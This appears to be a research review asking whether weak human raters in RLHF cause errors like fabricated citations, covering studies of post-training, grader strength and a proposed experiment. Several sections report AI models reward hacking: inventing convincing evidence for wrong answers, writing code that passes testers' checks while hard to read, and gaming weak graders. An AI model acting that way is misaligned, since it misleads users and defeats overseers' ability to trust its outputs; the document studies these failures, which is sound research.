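*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that RLHF usually trains a reward model to predict raters' preferences, then trains the language model to score well with that reward model. The usual method treats disagreement between raters as noise that averages out. Averaging removes random mistakes but keeps the ones most raters share, so an error that most raters find convincing can earn a high reward.

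Many raters lack expertise. *ClinAlign* (2026) collected 103,575 questions, about 7% of them medical, from public preference datasets and had three physicians judge the medical answers again. But experts are expensive, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) calls it notoriously hard to hire people who can judge long texts.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good ratings either. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited researchers with PhD-level expertise to check claims in their own specialties and told them that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they were right on only 60.8% of the hidden test claims. In mental health, experts may disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 for ratings of one aspect of chatbot answers, meaning that less than 9% of the variation in scores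 came from differences between the answers. A model trained on such ratings would mostly learn the raters' personal views.

We could treat domains as a natural experiment only if we knew how good the raters were in each one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* notes that preference data don't reliably identify the raters. In mathematics and programming, developers can also automatically reward correct answers or working code, so a low error rate there may have little to do with the raters.

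Fabricated citations are a particularly poor test of raters' expertise, because spotting one takes no legal training. A rater who approves an invented case may have lacked time or access to a legal database.

### Rival explanations for a gap

Even if someone ranked domains by their raters' skill and found more documented failures where raters were weaker, other differences between the domains could produce the same result.

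| Rival explanation | How it could create a gap | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | More documents written with AI give more chances for error | Count errors per document |
| Task difficulty | A brief needs dozens of exact references, and most emails need none | Match the tasks |
| Thin training data | Models have read little about obscure cases or rare diseases | Match how widely known the facts are |
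| Lack of search tools | Without a database, the model answers from memory | Give the model the same access everywhere |
| Users' skill | Some users don't know that chatbots invent sources | Audit the output before a user edits it |
| Chance of detection | An opposing lawyer looks for mistakes, but a client may not | Check every output |

Factors other than human rating can have large effects on error rates. In the HalluHard benchmark, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical questions by about two thirds, even though the same people had rated the model in both cases. Whether users check the output also matters. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers told the court that they had lacked the time to check citations carefully.

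Task difficulty is especially hard to separate from weak rating, because questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for raters too. Even if perfect raters had trained it, a model would probably make more mistakes about an obscure point of bankruptcy law than about parking fines. An ordinary rater would also miss more of the bankruptcy mistakes. If harder domains also have weaker rating, comparing domains cannot show which of the two causes the errors.

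Five domains are also too few to separate the causes statistically. With one error rate per domain and seven possible causes (the six in the table plus weak rating), infinitely many combinations of effects fit the data perfectly.

### More convincing errors can shorten the record

Errors that look right to raters will often look right to users, judges and clients too, so they are less likely to be detected. A domain where weak human rating causes more errors can therefore have fewer documented errors.

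Suppose a model gives 1,000 wrong answers. The user misses a share p of them, and a later checker independently misses the same share. Only the 1,000 × p × (1 − p) errors that the user misses and the checker finds can enter the record. Both miss another 1,000 × p². The table shows how these counts change if training makes the errors more convincing without changing their number.

| Share missed at each check | Errors that can enter the record | Errors nobody finds |
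|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 30% | 90 → 210 | 10 → 90 |
| Rises from 40% to 65% | 240 → 228 | 160 → 423 |
| Rises from 50% to 90% | 250 → 90 | 250 → 810 |

When errors are more convincing, the record grows in the first case, barely changes in the second and shrinks in the third. In all three cases, more errors go undiscovered. If both checkers tend to miss the same errors, which is likely, even fewer can enter the record.

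The number of documented cases in a domain does little to support the argument that weak human rating causes errors, because the argument fits both high and low counts. Someone who believes it could cite law's thousands of cases as evidence, and could also say that consulting has almost none because the errors there have become too convincing to notice.

### A user's missed check is weak evidence about raters

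In the Louisiana case of the unread brief, the lawyer didn't check the brief, and the law clerk caught the false quotations. The people who rated Claude's answers during training had no role in what the lawyer or the clerk did. If the lawyer had read Claude's corrected version and removed the false quotations, there would probably be no ruling, but the quality of the training ratings would have been the same.

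The ruling shows that the model could still produce false quotations after its training. But better raters might only have reduced the rate of such errors from, say, 5% to 1%. A 1% rate would still produce enough errors to fill a database if enough people filed drafts without reading them.

### Fake citations before and after post-training

To learn how training affects errors, researchers need to compare models with known training histories and check everything the models write. Naboulsi (2026) did this for citations in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Naboulsi published the hypotheses and planned analysis before asking any model a question.

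The 900 questions covered academic research, medicine and US federal case law in equal numbers. In each field, a third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source.

Naboulsi tested 12 versions, or checkpoints, of open models. They came from two sizes of Tülu-3 and from OLMo-2, each at four stages. The first stage is the base model, which has been trained only to predict text. Further training, called post-training, produces the other three. The second stage has been trained to imitate example answers, the third has also been trained on preferences between answers, and the fourth is the final release.

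Each version answered every question under four prompts: the question alone, a request for at least two citations, permission to admit uncertainty, and a request that asked for a long answer but didn't mention sources. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations. Software looked these up in databases, and a language model with web search reviewed those the databases didn't confirm. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, for all 12 versions combined.

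| Prompt | Academic | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 38.7% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| Request for citations | 48.4% | 54.5% | 53.7% |
| Permission to be uncertain | 11.3% | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Request for a long answer | 45.3% | 43.9% | 22.2% |

With the question alone, law had by far the lowest rate. When the prompt asked for citations, law overtook academic research and almost matched medicine. The same models produced every row, so changing the prompt reordered the fields. Legal answers to the citation prompt also contained more citations (1.94 on average, against 1.23 in academic research and 1.28 in medicine), which gave them more chances to include a fake. Lawyers often need citations, so they would encounter fake ones more often than most people even if every field had equally good raters.

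Naboulsi estimates that asking for citations raised the fabrication rate in post-trained versions from 34.2% to 73.7% but lowered it in base models from 9.0% to 0.8%. The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a long answer had a much smaller effect on the post-trained versions, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

The low rates for base models do not show caution. Only 5.3% of the OLMo-2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76% for its final release. When Naboulsi added three more versions, the difference fell to 41.5 points, partly because the Qwen2.5-72B base model behaved more like a post-trained one. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations.

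The difference was similar in every field, at 48.5 points in academic research, 48.9 in medicine and 42.5 in law. Post-training may have affected law more. For well-known sources, each training stage multiplied the odds of a fabricated citation by about 2.4 in academic research and 3.4 in law. But law started from a much lower rate, and this comparison was not among the main tests Naboulsi had registered.

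In the smaller Tülu-3 series, most of the increase came before preference training. The share of answers with a fabricated citation was 9% for the base model, 36% after it had learned to imitate examples, 51% after preference training and 53% in the final release. Preference training may have added to the increase, but Naboulsi did not vary who supplied the preferences.

Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most for obscure but real sources, where a model has trouble recalling the right source and an invented one would look just as good. With 12 versions there was no significant sign of this, and with 15 the increase was, if anything, slightly smaller for obscure sources than for well-known ones.

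The comparison between fields also depends on how the analysis treats citations that nobody could verify, which made up 9.37% of legal citations (1,524 of 16,263) but only 0.10% of academic and 0.15% of medical ones. The main analysis did not count them as fabricated, and it left out answers whose citations were all unverifiable, so it may understate law's fabrication rate. Counting all of them as fabricated raises law's share of fabricated citations from 31.3% to 40.7%, while academic research stays at about 50% and medicine at 58%. Law still has the lowest share, and Naboulsi's main conclusions don't change. The language model that reviewed the citations had no access to CourtListener, so it may have accepted citations with real case names but the wrong volume or page number.

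The checking had other weaknesses. Naboulsi checked 150 citations by hand, without a second annotator, and found that the system had caught 78% of the fabricated ones and that 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. The databases had also wrongly confirmed many fabricated citations. Without a correction for this, the 47.8-point figure would have been 33.5.

Naboulsi also built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final OLMo-2 release higher than the base model in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations. A rater who counted sources without opening them might therefore reward fabrication, although this doesn't show that real raters did. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that has to cite sources from memory may invent some even if nobody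 rewarded it for that. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven".

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

An earlier experiment used real people to test whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which imitated how people in a pilot study had checked code.

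Wen and colleagues then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after this training. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. These limits did not apply to the human judgments behind the reward.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
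| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate than before. The models had learned to invent better evidence for wrong answers about the stories and to write programs that were harder to read but still passed the testers' own checks. Models that Wen and colleagues rewarded for correct answers became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

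ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later review of the experiment's code, reports that the software cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models did not see the stories at all. In a repeat of the Chatbot Arena version with complete stories, a newer model and written reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. With shortened stories and the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

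Wen's team replied that they limited the information intentionally, as part of a realistic evaluation. Even so, a reward model that was never given the story is a much weaker judge than a non-expert who has read it. The original result may show what happens when training gives the model almost no way to earn reward by answering correctly. The reviewers re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people, so they haven't shown that the effect is absent elsewhere. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create incentives to mislead.

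The main limitation for the argument about domains is that Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, as they acknowledge.

### Changing only the grader

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to varying raters' skill within one domain, but with AI graders rather than human ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both graders checked answers against a list of criteria, and the training was otherwise the same. Three leading models then served as a reference panel. The last two rows of the table show how many of the criteria newly credited by a grader during training were rejected by all three panel models.

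| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, weak grader | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, strong grader | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits rejected, weak grader | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| New credits rejected, strong grader | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

On HealthBench, the copy trained with the weak medical grader improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other copy kept improving. The weak grader's inaccurate marks therefore harmed the training.

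This is decent evidence that weak grading can cause errors. The experiment also shows a small gap between domains, as predicted. The weak grader was worse at science, and more of the new credits there were undeserved. The gap was much smaller with the strong grader, which was about equally good in both fields. But two fields are too few to rule out other differences, such as criteria that were easier to satisfy superficially in science.

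Even with the strong grader, judges who didn't use the list of criteria preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. The trained model covered more of the listed points but had become less accurate and less concise.

The argument about domains assumes that problems start when a model becomes more capable than its raters. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked whether a grader's own skill matters more than how much more skilled it is than the model. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using graders of various sizes. With a weak grader, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%, while the share of its answers that the grader accepted rose from 68% to 100%. With the best grader, accuracy stayed at 33% and acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%.

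The number of wrong answers the grader ended up accepting depended largely on how well it could tell right answers from wrong ones. In two planned comparisons, the grader with the larger lead over its model started accepting many wrong answers sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the lead were decisive. Wang had only 12 combinations of model and grader, too few to separate the effect of the grader's skill from that of its lead. If the grader's own skill is what matters, a field could be at risk because its raters are poor at spotting errors, even if the model knows no more than they do.

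A model's errors also depend on the kind of mistake its grader makes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model with several flawed graders while an exact checker measured the true score of every output. One grader did not penalise unnecessary citations, and the model learned to add more of them. Its final score from that grader was 0.97, but its true score was 0.69. Training with the exact checker instead raised the true score from 0.73 to 0.87.

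Other results conflict. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), models trained on their own verdicts on mathematics problems. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Stronger graders did not solve the problem. But a model in *RLSR* (2025) improved substantially at mathematics with a grader weaker than itself, perhaps because checking a solution can be easier than finding one.

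It is unclear how far any of this applies to human raters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people and weaker AI models respond differently to debate. *REALM* (2026) directly varies annotator reliability from nearly random to high, but its annotators are simulated.

### The case for using incident records

Incident records can show real stakes, which these experiments lack. In *Payne v. State*, invented cases got past a trial judge, and no mathematics benchmark could have shown that this would happen.

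The strongest argument that weak human rating causes errors would be agreement between independent records. Errors reach court rulings when judges or opposing parties notice them, audits of papers find them with software, and medical case reports depend on curious doctors. If all three records showed more errors in fields with weaker raters, a difference in detection would be an unlikely explanation, because the same bias would have to arise in three separate ways.

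If independent records agreed on which domains have the most errors, that would be evidence that weak human rating causes errors, but it wouldn't rule out most of the other explanations. Difficult questions, thin training data and missing search tools would produce the same agreement, because they cause errors no matter who is looking. The existing results are also not very consistent. When Naser asked models for references, the fabrication rate was lowest in AI and language processing, but in the audit of 111 million references, computer science papers had more hallucinated references than papers in most other fields, partly because their authors seem to use AI more.

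Comparing error rates before and after a change in raters would be more informative than comparing them between fields. Suppose a developer replaced lay raters with physicians for medical questions and kept the same raters for law. If the error rate on a fixed set of questions in each field then fell from 20% to 12% in medicine and from 20% to 18% in law, the extra 6-point drop in medicine would be decent evidence that the physicians helped. Developers could publish such comparisons without revealing any user's conversations.

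### An experiment that could separate the causes

A proper test would train separate copies of one base model on ratings from lawyers, physicians and lay people. All three groups would rate the same answers to legal and medical questions, with equal time and the same search tools. The legal and medical questions would be similar in length, number of references required and how well known the facts are. Because lawyers would also rate medical answers and physicians legal ones, the test could separate the effect of knowing a field from the effects of general care and intelligence.

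Experts would then check every answer from the finished copies, without knowing which copy had written it. The results might look like this:

| Invented error rates | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Copy rated by lawyers | 10% | 16% |
| Copy rated by physicians | 16% | 10% |
| Copy rated by lay people | 16% | 16% |

In this example, raters' expertise in a field would reduce errors by 6 percentage points. Question difficulty and search tools could not explain the difference, because all the copies would answer the same questions with the same tools. If every copy instead had an error rate of 10% in law and 16% in medicine, the raters' expertise would not explain the gap between the fields.

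The researchers would need about 490 answers per copy in each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16%. They would also need several copies for each group of raters, because training results vary by chance. In four of Wang's runs with the same model and grader, one passed the main threshold for accepting wrong answers at step 119, while the other three ran for at least 150 steps without passing it.

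The researchers should train another set of copies on answers whose correct marks are known. In Wang's experiment, rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one, so the grader may not have caused the smaller model's failure to improve. The researchers should also ask ordinary users to look for errors in the answers because, if the argument is right, weak rating makes errors more convincing as well as more common.

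The expert audit would be the most expensive part. Specialists in *DeepFact* were right on only 60.8% of the test claims, so auditors would need more time, a second expert for each answer, and planted errors to measure how many they miss.

Even a clear result would cover only the difference between lay people and experts. To learn about models that outperform experts, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with increasingly strong models, on tasks with answers fixed in advance, and see whether expert ratings still helped.
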